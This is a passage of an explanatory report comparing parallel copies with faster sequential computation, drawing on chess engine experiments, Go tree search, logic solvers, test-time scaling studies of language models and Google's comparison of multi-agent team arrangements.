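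Rating gains depend heavily on the openings used, so a small gain from the normal starting position doesn't show that extra search has stopped finding better moves. At one minute per side, Stockfish 17 was 164 points stronger than Stockfish 14 with openings that give one side an advantage, but only 72 points stronger with more balanced openings. The Stockfish developers therefore also measure how much extra time the weaker program needs to match the stronger one, which depends much less on the openings. Stockfish 14 needed about 6 times as long at ten seconds per side and about 16 times as long at one minute. These time ratios are more useful than rating points for comparing extra copies with extra speed.

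### A 2016 program on 1990s hardware

IBM's Deep Blue, which beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had 30 processors and 480 custom chess chips. In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), the LessWrong user hippke estimated how slow a computer could be and still play at Kasparov's level with Stockfish 8, a 2016 program that evaluates positions using hand-written rules rather than a neural network.

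hippke ran all the games on modern hardware and imitated slower computers by limiting the number of positions Stockfish could search in a game. The restricted versions played about 10,000 matches against less restricted ones and against older programs with known ratings. For a fixed thinking time, each limit corresponds to a processor speed. hippke used old benchmarks to convert these speeds to millions of instructions per second (MIPS), and then to the years when such processors were on sale. He estimated the error at about 20% for compute and up to two years for the dates.

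Stockfish 8 rated about 3,400 on current hardware under tournament conditions and about 3,000 on the compute of a 1997 desktop. Its rating fell to 2,850, the same as Kasparov's, at 68 MIPS. A 100 MHz Intel 486, on sale from 1994, delivered about 70 MIPS. By this estimate, an ordinary desktop could have matched Kasparov three years before Deep Blue did, if the program had existed.

A year later hippke repeated the work in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* and published the commands. This time the starting point was a published rating of 3,302, for a computer that searched about 17.5 million positions per move. He had Stockfish 8 play itself at half the compute, noted the loss in rating, and went on halving:

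| Positions per move | Rating | Loss from the last halving |
|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3,302 | |
| 8.7 million | 3,288 | 14 |
| 4.4 million | 3,268 | 20 |
| 2.2 million | 3,240 | 28 |
| 1.1 million | 3,205 | 35 |
| 546,000 | 3,097 | 108 |
| 273,000 | 3,030 | 67 |
| 137,000 | 2,977 | 53 |
| 68,000 | 2,802 | 175 |
| 34,000 | 2,716 | 86 |
| 17,000 | 2,439 | 277 |
| 8,500 | 2,238 | 201 |
| 4,300 | 1,903 | 335 |

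He now estimated that hardware from 1997, rather than 1994, would have been enough to reach Kasparov's level, whereas the best desktop programs of the time did not reach it until about 2006. The exact year is rough. In his benchmarks, a Pentium 75 from 1995 searched 6,200 positions per second. At 22.5 seconds per move, the time used for the published rating, it would search about 140,000 positions, enough for about 2,980 points in the table. He also warned that matching speeds to years could be off by a factor of a few.

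Commenters on hippke's post argued over whether the first rows fit a rule of thumb that doubling the compute adds about 70 points. Values in an older forum discussion, *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?*, had ranged from about 70 to 194, depending on the program and the number of positions. The commenters were surprised that the gain had shrunk so much by a million positions per move. One suspected that people often mistake a steady logarithmic gain for a curve that flattens out. hippke replied that the rule was forum wisdom and might not be definitive. He added data for another program, Houdini 3, whose gain fell below 70 points only above 4 million positions per move.

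The doubts about the first rows of his table are reasonable. Those rows come from matches of 100 games, where chance can shift the result by some 30 points either way, and the command he published loads no opening book. The three halvings from 17.5 to 2.2 million positions lowered the rating by 62 points in total, while the Stockfish developers found that eight times the thinking time raised it by 218 in a roughly similar range. His table probably exaggerates how soon the gain from extra search shrinks. If the true loss per halving in these rows is larger, Stockfish needed somewhat faster hardware to reach Kasparov's level.

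These experiments measure the effect of better algorithms. Stockfish 8 on the slow computer had no more thinking time than a 1997 program would have had, but it made better use of each position. This kind of progress has continued. The Stockfish project reports that version 17 analyses games at least six times faster than version 14 at about the same quality, and that version 19 is up to 44 points stronger than version 18 in the project's own tests.

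The Pentium 75 could search 17.5 million positions per move if it spent 47 minutes on each. It would then play at a rating of about 3,300, and 40 moves would take 31 hours. The experiments assume that more time can make up for slower hardware, since they use short games on a fast machine to represent longer games on a slow one.

A slow machine can make up for its speed if given enough time, but a longer search needs more memory for its table of results. A small memory therefore becomes a greater handicap the longer the machine runs. *Useful data* reports that in games of one minute per side, cutting the table from 64 megabytes to 1 lowered playing strength by 48 points. In games of four minutes, playing strength was 95 points lower with a 1-megabyte table than with a 256-megabyte one. Old computers had little memory, and hippke did not reduce memory in his first experiment, so his estimates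 for the 1990s are slightly too favourable.

### Go and searches guided by statistics

Go has too many moves per position, and positions too hard to evaluate by simple rules, for alpha-beta search to work well. From 2006, Go programs instead used Monte Carlo tree search, which builds up statistics from many simulated games. Each round has four steps. The program follows the most promising moves through the part of the tree it has already built, adds a new position, estimates who will win from there, and updates the statistics of every move on the path. In a common version, the most promising move is the one with the highest value of

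w/n + c·√(ln N / n),

where the program has tried the move n times and won w of them, N is the number of visits to the position, and c sets how much it favours moves it has rarely tried.

The simplest way to use more processors is to run several simulations from each new position, which gives a more precise estimate of its value but doesn't deepen the tree. A second way is to build separate trees and add up their statistics at the end, so the processors hardly need to communicate. The third is to have all threads work on one shared tree, so each can use what the others find.

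When threads share a search tree, each one chooses a path without the results of simulations that are still running. With 64 threads, up to 63 results can be missing, and all 64 threads might choose the same path. The usual remedy is virtual loss, which counts every unfinished simulation as a defeat until its result arrives. Suppose one move has won 6 of 10 simulations and another 5 of 9, leaving aside the second term of the formula. The first thread takes the first move, which temporarily drops to 6 of 11, or 54.5%. The next thread then takes the second move, which is at 55.6%.

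Segal (2010), in *On the Scalability of Parallel UCT*, used the Go program Fuego to test how much staleness weakens a parallel search on an idealised machine with no communication delays. The search scaled almost perfectly to at least 64 threads with virtual loss, but only to eight without it. The speedup depended heavily on how long the program had for each move, as it did later for Stockfish. With 64 threads, a search of 6,400 simulations has about 100 rounds in which threads can use one another's results, while a search of 640 has only ten. Segal also concluded that thousands of threads would not help in normal games, partly because Fuego's play stopped improving with more search, whether parallel or not.

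Clusters of machines did much worse at the time because results took longer to travel between machines. Segal notes that at the 2009 Computer Olympiad, the program Zen on a single four-core machine beat both Fuego on ten eight-core machines and MoGo on twenty 32-core machines. Zen was a different program, so its wins don't measure how much the clusters lost to delay, though they show that a better program could overcome a 160-fold disadvantage in cores.

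AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that first beat a professional player on a full-sized board, used neural networks to suggest moves and judge positions. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) compared a version running on one machine, with 48 processors and 8 graphics chips, to a version distributed over many machines, with 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips. The distributed version won 77% of the games between them and rated 250 points higher. Increasing the hardware to 1,920 processors and 280 graphics chips added only 28 points. Measuring how much of the extra hardware was wasted would require a match against the single machine with about 22 times the thinking time.

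Computation used for training can also replace search. A 2021 study tested this with Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides. Programs of many sizes were trained on small boards with the method of AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, which learns by playing itself. Each tenfold increase in training compute let a program reach the same strength with about one fifteenth of the search, until almost no search remained. Training happens before the game, and many machines can play the practice games at once, so a developer with many processors can use them in advance to shorten the sequential search later needed for each decision. This is useful when the same skill is needed many times, and much less so when the problem is new and arises only once.

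### Logic solvers

When the task is to prove that no solution exists, a logic solver's work is easier to divide among threads than a game program's. A chess program can skip most positions after finding one good reply, so a thread that starts on them too early may do unnecessary work. A proof that no solution exists has to cover every case, so one thread's result never makes another thread's work unnecessary.

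Part of the search in modern logic solvers is also sequential. When a set of choices leads to a contradiction, the solver works out which of them caused it and adds a rule that forbids that combination. Later parts of the search use these rules to skip cases. If many processors each start from scratch, they must derive the same rules again or send them to one another.

Cube-and-conquer is a compromise between splitting and learning. A look-ahead solver tries both values of each variable and picks the variable whose two values both simplify the problem most. It splits the problem on that variable and repeats. Each resulting list of choices, called a cube, defines one subproblem, which is finished by a second solver that learns from contradictions. Some subproblems stay very hard if there are too few cubes, while too many waste time on splitting and throw away learned rules too often. A good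 division can reduce the total work even on one processor, because the look-ahead solver chooses the early splits better than the second solver would.

Cube-and-conquer scaled almost perfectly on the Pythagorean triples problem. The total processor time divided by the 800 cores is about 44 hours, close to the two days the run took, so the cores must have been busy nearly all the time. When a solution exists, a parallel search can gain more or less than this, depending on where the solution lies and how much the running times vary.

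In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) ran solvers about twenty years old on new computers and modern solvers on computers about twenty years old. They found that for solvers too, two decades of progress in algorithms had at least as much effect as two decades of progress in hardware.

Better algorithms can also change how many parallel copies it takes to match a given increase in hardware speed. In the chess example, a program without cutoffs could give 1,600 processors one position each and finish in a single step, but it would do twenty times the work of alpha-beta search. Cutoffs and learned rules save work by making later steps depend on earlier ones. The more a program relies on them, the harder it is to divide the remaining work among processors, but they usually save enough work that the better algorithm still finishes sooner on any realistic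 number of processors.

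## Experiments with language models: more samples or longer reasoning

Like a logic solver, a language model can start afresh many times or build on its earlier results. Parallel sampling generates many independent answers, then picks one or combines them. Sequential scaling extends one line of reasoning through longer thought or repeated revision. Most experiments let both methods generate the same total number of tokens. This roughly equalises total compute, but the sequential run takes much longer.

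### How the methods work

To take a majority vote, a program gives the model the same question N times. The model picks each token partly at random, so the answers can differ. The program extracts the final answer from each response and returns the most common one. The method suits questions with short answers, such as a number, because two essays or two pieces of code rarely match.

In best-of-N sampling, one model generates N answers, a second model scores them, and the program returns the answer with the highest score. A weighted version adds up the scores of identical answers and returns the answer with the highest total. With a verifier, such as a test suite or proof checker, the program can return an answer that passes, without a scoring model.

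With enough hardware to run them in parallel, N samples take little longer than one. Beam search is slower, as Huang, Damani and colleagues point out in *Latency and Token-Aware Test-Time Compute* (2025). At each step, the model writes several continuations of each partial solution, a scoring model rates them, and only the best are kept. The next step can't start until all the continuations have been written and rated.

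The simplest sequential method is to let the model write more before it answers. If it would stop early, the program can suppress the end-of-text marker and add a prompt to continue. In repeated revision, the model writes a complete answer, then a criticism of it, then a new answer with both in its input. If an answer takes a minute to write, 60 samples written in parallel take about a minute on enough hardware, while 60 revisions take at least an hour.

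Two papers from 2024 started much of this research. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues studied coverage, the share of problems for which at least one sample is correct. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports their finding that coverage kept rising with more samples, while the accuracy of answers chosen by voting or scoring models levelled off. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, Snell, Lee and colleagues found that best-of-N did well on easy questions and beam search on harder ones. Choosing the method to suit the question could beat best-of-N with a half to a quarter of the computation. But as Huang and colleagues note, judging the difficulty required either the correct answers or many trial samples, which is impractical in ordinary use.

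### Comparisons at the same number of tokens

*The Sequential Edge* (Sharma and Chopra, 2025) reports the strongest result in favour of sequential scaling. The study tested five open models, from GPT-OSS-20B to Qwen3-235B and Kimi-K2, on two sets of 30 competition problems (AIME 2024 and 2025) and on graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond). Each model wrote three, six or nine answers of up to 4,096 tokens. In the parallel runs, the answers were independent and a majority vote decided the final result. In the sequential runs, each new answer followed a prompt to review the earlier reasoning and correct any errors, and a vote among the successive answers decided the final result.

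The sequential runs were more accurate in 43 of 45 comparisons, or 95.6%, with one tie and one loss. In the largest gap, Qwen3-235B solved 76.7% of the AIME 2025 problems with six sequential steps and 30.0% with six separate answers. Many other gaps were small, and on AIME a single problem is worth 3.3 percentage points. Averaging their results over the 15 pairs of model and test gives:

| Number of answers | Separate answers with a vote | Successive answers |
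|---|---|---|
| 3 | 48.9% | 60.9% |
| 6 | 53.6% | 69.4% |
| 9 | 55.5% | 69.4% |

Three successive answers did better than a vote among nine separate ones. A copy running three times as fast could write three successive answers in the time a normal copy takes to write one, so in this experiment tripling the speed was better than running nine copies at normal speed.

Wang and colleagues found nearly the opposite in *Scaling over Scaling*. They tested two small reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, using up to 32 answers or rounds of rethinking per problem. On AIME 2024, the smaller model scored 53.3% with a vote among 32 samples. After 32 rounds of rethinking, it scored 30.0%, the same as with a single answer. The larger model scored 76.7% with voting and 73.3% with rethinking. On MATH-500, a set of 500 high-school competition problems, the larger model's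 two scores were within half a point of each other.

The limit on answer length probably explains much of the disagreement. Sharma and Chopra stopped each answer at 4,096 tokens, which is short for a hard competition problem. Each parallel attempt had to fit within that limit, while six successive answers gave the model up to 24,576 tokens to develop a single argument. The models in *Scaling over Scaling* could write up to 32,000 tokens in every attempt, so each sample already contained a long chain of reasoning. Neither study varied the limit enough to test this explanation. If it is right, more samples can't make up for a chain too short to finish the problem, but once the chain is long enough, more samples may help more than further revision.

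### Comparisons at the same number of seconds

Token counts also don't reflect how efficiently hardware can generate separate answers in parallel. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*, measured both tokens and time for s1.1-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. A single chain needed about 2,500 tokens to reach 83.3% on MATH-500. A vote among shorter parallel answers needed about 21,600 tokens to reach the same score, nearly nine times as many, but was 1.6 times as fast.

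This is because a chip has to read all the model's weights from memory, about 64 gigabytes for a model of this size, to produce one more token for a single answer. The arithmetic takes less time than the reading, so the processor is idle for much of each step. The chip can use the same weights for several answers at once, and each extra answer of 1,024 tokens adds only about 0.25 gigabytes to read. With sixteen answers, the chip therefore reads about 68 gigabytes per step instead of 64.25, or 6% more, and produces 16 times as many tokens.

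This is how sequential scaling can use fewer tokens while parallel scaling takes less time. If the vote needs nine times the tokens but the hardware generates them 16 times as fast, the vote should take a little over half the time, which is close to what the study measured. But a vote can be faster only if it eventually reaches the same accuracy. In many of Sharma and Chopra's tests, the vote among nine answers scored well below three successive answers.

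The advantage also depends on spare capacity. Wang and colleagues note that a large server handling hundreds or thousands of requests already uses each reading of the weights for many answers, so arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. Generating nine times the tokens then takes up about nine times as much of the machine's capacity. Someone using a whole machine for one problem, by contrast, can run the extra copies almost entirely on capacity that would otherwise be idle.

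Their measurements also allow a direct comparison of more copies with more speed. Besides running parallel answers, they made a single answer 1.7 times as fast with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together. The fast copy can use the time it saves to write up to twice as many tokens. Grouping their MATH-500 results for s1.1-32B by running time gives:

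| Running time | One copy | Parallel copies with a vote | One copy at 1.7 times the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91–97 seconds | 75.0% | 79.4% | 83.4% |
| 158–162 seconds | 83.4% | 86.2% | 84.9% |
| 242–285 seconds | 84.9% | 88.3% | 85.4% |

With about a minute and a half, extra speed raised accuracy more than extra copies did, because a single chain was still too short and doubling its length added eight points. With more time, extra copies helped more, because a longer chain added little while a vote still corrected occasional errors. Combining the two gave the highest accuracy, 85.9% in 96 seconds and 92.7% in 283 seconds.

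Adding chips is a less effective way to speed up a single answer. Zhao, Lv and colleagues (2025) found in *Are We Scaling the Right Thing?* that a 14-billion-parameter model split across four processors ran only 1.7 times as fast on average as on one. A 1.5-billion-parameter model ran more slowly on several processors than on one, probably because the processors spent so much time exchanging results. Four processors could instead run four separate copies of a model without communicating.

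### When to stop sampling

In *Scaling over Scaling*, Wang and colleagues turned the formula for success within N attempts into a rule for when to stop. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and F is the highest success rate the model can reach, attempt number N + 1 adds

F · p · (1 − p)^N

to the chance of success. Their rule is to stop when this falls below a chosen threshold ε, which first happens at

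N* = ln(ε/(F · p)) / ln(1 − p), rounded up.

With F = 0.9 and a threshold of one percentage point, the rule allows 10 attempts if p is 30% and 33 if p is 3%. If p is 1%, it allows none, because even the first attempt adds only 0.9 points, yet a hundred attempts would have a 57% chance of success. A fixed threshold may suit a service that answers many routine questions, but it would cut off the search too early on problems that need a long one.

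They compared the rule's predictions with the points at which gains actually stopped on MATH-500. For parallel samples, the correlation was 0.74 with the smaller model and 0.80 with the larger. This is weaker support than it seems, because they estimated p for each test problem from the same 32 samples they used to find where the gains stopped. Their estimate for revisions also looks wrong. It sets p to k/32 for a problem first solved in round k, so problems solved later get a higher estimated chance of success per round. The usual estimate would be 1/k.

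The formula gives the chance that at least one sample is correct. The program still has to identify that sample, and the chance that any one attempt is correct may be close to zero. Voting has a further problem when copies make the same errors.

### Errors that copies share

A majority vote removes errors that scatter over many different answers, but it lowers accuracy when one wrong answer is more common than the right one, because all the samples share the model's bias. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 30% of the time, one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, and various other answers the rest of the time. A vote among 100 samples is then right only about 11% of the time, and a vote among 1,000 is almost never right.

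The small models in *Scaling over Scaling* plateau, as one would expect from this. On the science questions, they gained little from a vote among 32 samples instead of four. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 39.4% with four samples, 39.9% with eight and 39.4% with 32, while the larger model rose from 55.1% with four to 56.6% with 32.

The remedy for shared errors is variety among the copies. Rance, Pizzati and colleagues (2026) give some indirect evidence for this in *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling*. They had different models take turns revising answers and compared several combinations. The two that helped least were a pair from the same family (GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B) and a pair of similar ability. Models from one family may share more mistakes, though the experiment did not measure how often two models made the same mistake.

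### Correct answers that nobody picks

A model sometimes writes a correct answer that the selection method then discards. In *Scaling over Scaling*, the smaller model solved 24 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once in 32 samples, but the vote chose a correct answer for only 16. Coverage is less informative on multiple-choice tests. The same model's 32 samples included the right option for 96.5% of the science questions, but 32 random guesses among the four options would include it 99.99% of the time.

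Yang and colleagues studied selection in more detail with five low-priced reasoning models: DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B, GLM-5, MiniMax M2.5 and Qwen3-Next-80B. For each of 100 programming tasks, every model wrote three programs, read them and chose the best. Of the 500 sets of programs, 457 contained at least one correct program, but the models submitted a correct one in only 376 cases.

Most of the losses occurred because the judging stage returned no usable choice, which the test counted as a failure. Submitting the first available program in such cases raised the total to 437 without any new computation. Choosing a program by running the candidates on the examples in the task description raised the total to 453, out of 457 sets that contained a correct program, even though those examples are an incomplete test suite. This method also cut the cost by 12 to 49% because it needed no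 judge.

The mathematics problems had no such test. Qwen3-Next wrote at least one correct solution to 38 of 60 problems but submitted a correct answer to only 30. On the other eight, it chose a wrong answer over a right one. Across all the models, judging with the same fallback yielded 186 correct submissions from 292 sets of answers, while a majority vote yielded 182. The difference is too small to show that judging is better, and judging used more compute.

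When no program can check the answers, a search with many copies has to rely on a judge or a vote. A vote works only if the right answer is the most common one, which is unlikely on the hardest problems.

### Problems the model almost never solves

More samples also help little when the model has almost no chance of producing a correct answer. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, the 7-billion-parameter model in *Scaling over Scaling* found at least one correct answer to 18 problems (60%) with four samples per problem, 18 with eight, and 21 (70%) with 32. A perfect checker would not have helped with the other nine, because none of their samples was correct.

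Rance and colleagues regard this as the main weakness of parallel sampling in long searches. They expected sequential methods to do better, since a model that reads its earlier work might reach ideas it would almost never produce from the question alone. But earlier studies had found little sign of this with unmodified models.

### Why revision gets stuck

Their explanation is that repeated revision settles too early on one group of similar answers. They call such a group an attractor, meaning that a run that reaches it is unlikely to leave at the next revision. To find attractors, they converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, grouped similar answers, and estimated how often runs moved between groups.

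The experiments tested three methods. In one, the model criticised and rewrote its answer, and in another it summarised its work before trying again. In the third, called recursive self-aggregation, it kept 12 answers at a time and wrote each new one after reading a random selection of the previous ones. Each method was run with GPT-OSS-120B, Gemma 3 12B and Granite 4.1 8B on two sets of olympiad-style mathematics problems and a set of questions about games. On average over the 27 combinations of method, model and question set, 53.8% of runs reached an attractor within the first four rounds. Recursive self-aggregation got stuck most often.

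About three quarters of all runs ended in an attractor. Getting stuck there does no harm if the answer is right, but some attractors contained only wrong answers even though another run on the same question had found a correct one. Rance and colleagues estimate that escaping from these attractors would add at least 5.8 percentage points to accuracy.

They then let a randomly chosen model write each new answer, so that a different model could leave a group where the previous one was stuck. The share of runs reaching an attractor within four rounds fell by 21.2 points compared with GPT-OSS-120B alone. Coverage was 3.3 points higher than with the same number of independent answers. This modest gain is evidence that building on earlier work can solve problems that repeated sampling misses.

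The two weaker models helped most when they took a small share of the turns. In one series of tests, coverage was highest when GPT-OSS-120B wrote about five sixths of the answers. Mixing also made runs more likely to abandon correct answers, so a simple mixture had lower final accuracy than GPT-OSS-120B alone. A version that balanced exploring with the mixture against using only GPT-OSS-120B outperformed that model alone by 2.2 points on one set of mathematics problems and 2.3 on the games. In the main tests, two of the methods ran for 60 rounds, so they would take about 60 times as long as 60 parallel samples.

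Revision can also undo correct work. Yang and colleagues describe the balance with a short formula. Let p be the share of first answers that are right, r the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and d the share of right answers that it spoils. The change in accuracy is

(1 − p) · r − p · d,

so revision helps only if p is less than r/(r + d). If a model repairs 20% of its wrong answers and spoils 5% of its right ones, revision helps as long as fewer than 80% of the first answers are right. A model that starts at 90% would lose 2.5 points. The better the model already is at a task, the more reliable its revisions have to be.

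In mathematics tests, one round of criticism and revision raised DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score from 46 to 48 problems out of 60. One of the two gains came from correcting an answer, and the other from answering a problem for which the model had submitted nothing the first time. Qwen3-Next's score fell from 31 to 30. On 160 tasks that required using several apps, a review after every two steps reduced Flash's successes from 78 to 55.

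Training can make revision more useful. *UniT* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trained a model that handles images and text on about 12,000 examples of step-by-step correction. The trained model matched best-of-N sampling with 2.5 times less computation. The untrained version could not judge its own images properly, and their quality fell quickly as it revised them.

### When longer reasoning stops helping

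Giving a single chain more tokens also brings smaller and smaller gains. In the latency study by Wang and colleagues, raising the limit for s1.1-32B from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens added 8.4 points on MATH-500. Doubling the limit to 4,096 added 1.5 points, and doubling it again to 8,192 added 0.5 while increasing the time from 281 to 420 seconds. Zhao and colleagues also found shrinking gains for models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters with limits of up to 16,000 tokens.

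The average in Sharma and Chopra's experiment stopped rising after six steps. Between six and nine steps, results improved for six of the 15 pairs of model and test, got worse for six and stayed the same for three. Qwen3-235B fell from 76.7% to 70.0% on AIME 2025, a difference of only two problems, so chance could account for some of these changes.

Earlier work found that longer reasoning can make results worse. According to Yang and colleagues, two studies showed that beyond a certain length, one long chain of reasoning does worse than parallel samples with the same total number of tokens. Another study, on AI agents, found that a higher setting for reasoning effort gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 combinations of model, agent software and test. In such cases, running one copy for longer can't replace running several copies, and a faster copy would only reach the plateau sooner.

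Most of these tests use problems that take a person minutes or hours and may require only a few thousand tokens of useful reasoning. A plateau on such a problem shows that a model may fail to make use of extra time, but it doesn't show that a search lasting weeks would stop making progress after a few thousand tokens.

### Can more computation make up for a weaker model?

Smaller models can draw more samples with the same compute. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, used the standard estimate that generating a token takes about two operations per parameter. A model with 1 billion parameters can therefore draw 70 samples with the compute that a 70-billion-parameter model uses for one. They calculated that developers who plan to sample repeatedly should train smaller models on much more data than usual. They tested models with fewer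 than a billion parameters on simple tasks, and they counted a problem as solved if any sample was right, which assumes that a correct sample can always be identified.

In *Scaling over Scaling*, the smaller model caught up with the larger one on easier problems. It scored 83.6% on MATH-500 by voting over 32 samples, while the larger model scored 82.0% with one answer. Both scored 40.0% on AIME 2025, and the smaller model was still slightly behind on the other two tests. Snell and colleagues had similarly found that a small model could match a much larger one only on problems the small model already solved some of the time.

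Yang and colleagues tested this against a frontier model, Claude Opus 5.5. Opus answered each task once, while the five cheaper models could use up to four times the token limit of a single answer. That limit was 131,072 tokens for mathematics and programming, far more than in the other studies, so even a single answer could include very long reasoning. The table shows the best result that any of the cheaper models achieved with one answer and with extra computation:

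| Tasks | Best cheaper model, one answer | Best cheaper model, extra computation | Opus 5.5, one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 mathematics problems | 46 | 52 | 57 |
| 100 programming tasks | 99 | 99 | 93 |
| 160 tasks with apps | 78 | 82 | 148 |
| 30 tasks in a computer terminal | 3 | 3 | 13 |

In mathematics, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash closed about half the gap with Opus by writing three solutions and judging them. At peak prices this cost $0.176 per problem, while Opus cost $0.103 and solved more. At Flash's half-price rate it would have been slightly cheaper than Opus but still less accurate. The other models remained further behind. Even with perfect selection, Qwen3-Next would have solved only 38 of the 60 problems, because all three of its attempts at the other 22 were wrong. The experiment used only three samples per problem, so it doesn't show whether hundreds would close the gap.

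Programming was the exception, but not because of extra computation. Flash solved 99 tasks with one answer, and Opus also scored 99 once the testers supplied a software library missing from the test machine. GPT-OSS-120B did improve with a second attempt, from 91 to 97.

These experiments don't measure how much a current frontier model gains from extra samples or revisions, because Opus is the only such model in them and it received neither. *Scaling over Scaling*, Huang and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues and the latency study used models with at most 32 billion parameters. Rance and colleagues tested models with up to 235 billion, but also left out frontier models. A stronger model starts with more correct answers, so a vote has fewer errors to fix and a careless revision is more likely to spoil a correct answer, but the model may also judge and repair its own work better. The saving from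 reading the weights once for several answers should carry over to frontier models more reliably, because it depends on the hardware rather than on how well the model reasons.

Copies are also harder to use on tasks with apps or a terminal, because an agent that sends a message or deletes a file changes its surroundings, and a program can't simply discard the attempt and try again. Yang and colleagues therefore had each model draft two or four plans, choose one, and carry out only that one. This lowered average success on the app tasks by more than four points. GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax M2.5 often left out plans or made invalid choices and so never acted, which makes their failures weak evidence about whether comparing plans is useful. Flash, which usually completed the procedure, rose from 78 successes to 82 with two plans and 81 with four.

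## Experiments with teams of AI agents

An agent here is a language model that works in steps and can use tools between them, such as a search engine or a program that runs code. A team of agents can divide a problem, with each agent working on one part and passing on its result, instead of every copy attempting the whole problem. The team may finish sooner than one agent, but its members use some of their computation on messages, and some of what one agent finds never reaches the others.

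### Dividing a task and merging the results

Often one agent acts as coordinator. It splits the task, writes instructions for several sub-agents, waits for their results, then combines them or hands out more work. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the Kimi Team's technical report on Moonshot AI's model of that name, describes agents summarising 24 hours of video game play recorded in 32 files. Sub-agents worked through separate segments at the same time and noted key moments, such as fights with powerful enemies. The main agent then combined their notes into a web page with timelines and clips.

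In this system, a sub-agent returns a single message when it finishes. It may have read hundreds of pages, but the coordinator sees only the message. This keeps the coordinator's input short, which matters because Kimi K2.5 can take in at most 256,000 tokens at once. However, the rest of the team loses whatever the message leaves out. If a sub-agent omits an odd detail because it seems irrelevant to its own part, the team can't connect it with a similar detail in another part. A single agent that had read both parts would have both details in its context, if they fit.

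Letting all the agents talk to one another preserves more of this information but requires much more communication as the team grows. Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) point out in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* that the number of possible pairs grows roughly with the square of the team's size. Eight agents form 28 pairs and 32 agents form 496, while a coordinator with 31 sub-agents needs only 31 links.

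Merging agents' results is easy when they only have to be ordered on a timeline. Merging parts of a program is harder, because two agents who write separate parts may make different assumptions about how the parts connect. Someone then has to find and fix the mismatch, usually after both parts are written, which adds to the task's serial depth.

### Google's comparison of five arrangements

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team. Most of the researchers work at Google. The teams differ in how the agents communicate:

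- In an independent team, three agents work separately, and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them.
- In a centralised team, a coordinator directs three sub-agents for up to five rounds and checks their work before combining it.
- In a decentralised team, three agents debate for three rounds and try to reach agreement.
- A hybrid team has a coordinator, but its sub-agents can also send one another some messages directly.

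An early version of the study covered 180 combinations of model, arrangement and task set. The latest version adds two task sets and covers 260. It includes nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the strongest of which were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The next table gives the single agent's average success rate and how much two of the teams changed it, in relative terms:

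| Tasks | Single agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +81% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | 0% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% | −50% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | −15% | −3% |
| Tasks in a computer terminal | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |

The 81% gain in financial analysis was a rise in success from 34.9% to 63.1%. Decentralised teams did almost as well on that task, and gained 9% on web research and 6% on office tasks. In Minecraft, all four kinds of team did 39 to 70% worse than a single agent. The average change across all tasks and teams was −0.3%.

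Kim and colleagues looked at records of individual runs to see why the results differed so much. For a question about a company merger, one sub-agent could study regulation and news, another the company's filings and a third the effect on operations. A single agent worked through these sources one at a time and covered them less thoroughly. In Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe for a stone wall, put the stone in the grid and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned the recipe lookup to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. Only the third was needed, since looking up a recipe takes no time and every agent can see the inventory.

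These results are weaker evidence about extra copies than they seem, because Kim and colleagues tried to give every arrangement the same number of reasoning tokens, an average of 4,800 per attempt. Each agent in a team therefore got fewer tokens than an agent working alone. This tests how best to divide a fixed amount of computation. Someone who adds copies to save time would let each of them run at full speed, so three copies would write three times as many tokens as one in the same time. With those extra tokens, the teams' performance in Minecraft would probably have dropped less, though they still couldn't have shortened a chain of three dependent steps.

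The budgets may not have been equal either. The single agent and the centralised team had almost the same average success rate (46.6% and 46.3%), but the study reports about three times as many successes per thousand tokens for the single agent, so the team must have used about three times as many tokens. The equal budget may have covered only the agents' own reasoning, not the messages between them.

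The teams in the study weren't designed for speed. A single agent could take at most ten steps, while a sub-agent in a centralised team could take up to 15 in sequence, three in each of five rounds. The coordinator also needed time between rounds. The gain in financial analysis was in accuracy. The study doesn't report running times, so it's unclear whether the teams finished sooner.

### How errors spread through a team

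The study's best-known numbers measure what Kim and colleagues call error amplification. The factor was 17.2 for independent teams, 7.8 for decentralised teams, 5.1 for hybrid teams and 4.4 for centralised teams. In *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, a summary for Google's research blog, Kim and Liu (2026) describe the factor as the rate at which one agent's mistake spreads to the final result.

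The full study defines the factor of 17 for independent teams as an estimate of how much extra work coordination failures cause, based on the tokens in the records of the runs. It does not mean that these teams make 17 times as many mistakes. The difference in failed tasks is small. Independent teams failed 63.0% of the time and single agents 53.4%, a ratio of 1.18. For centralised teams the ratio is 1.01.

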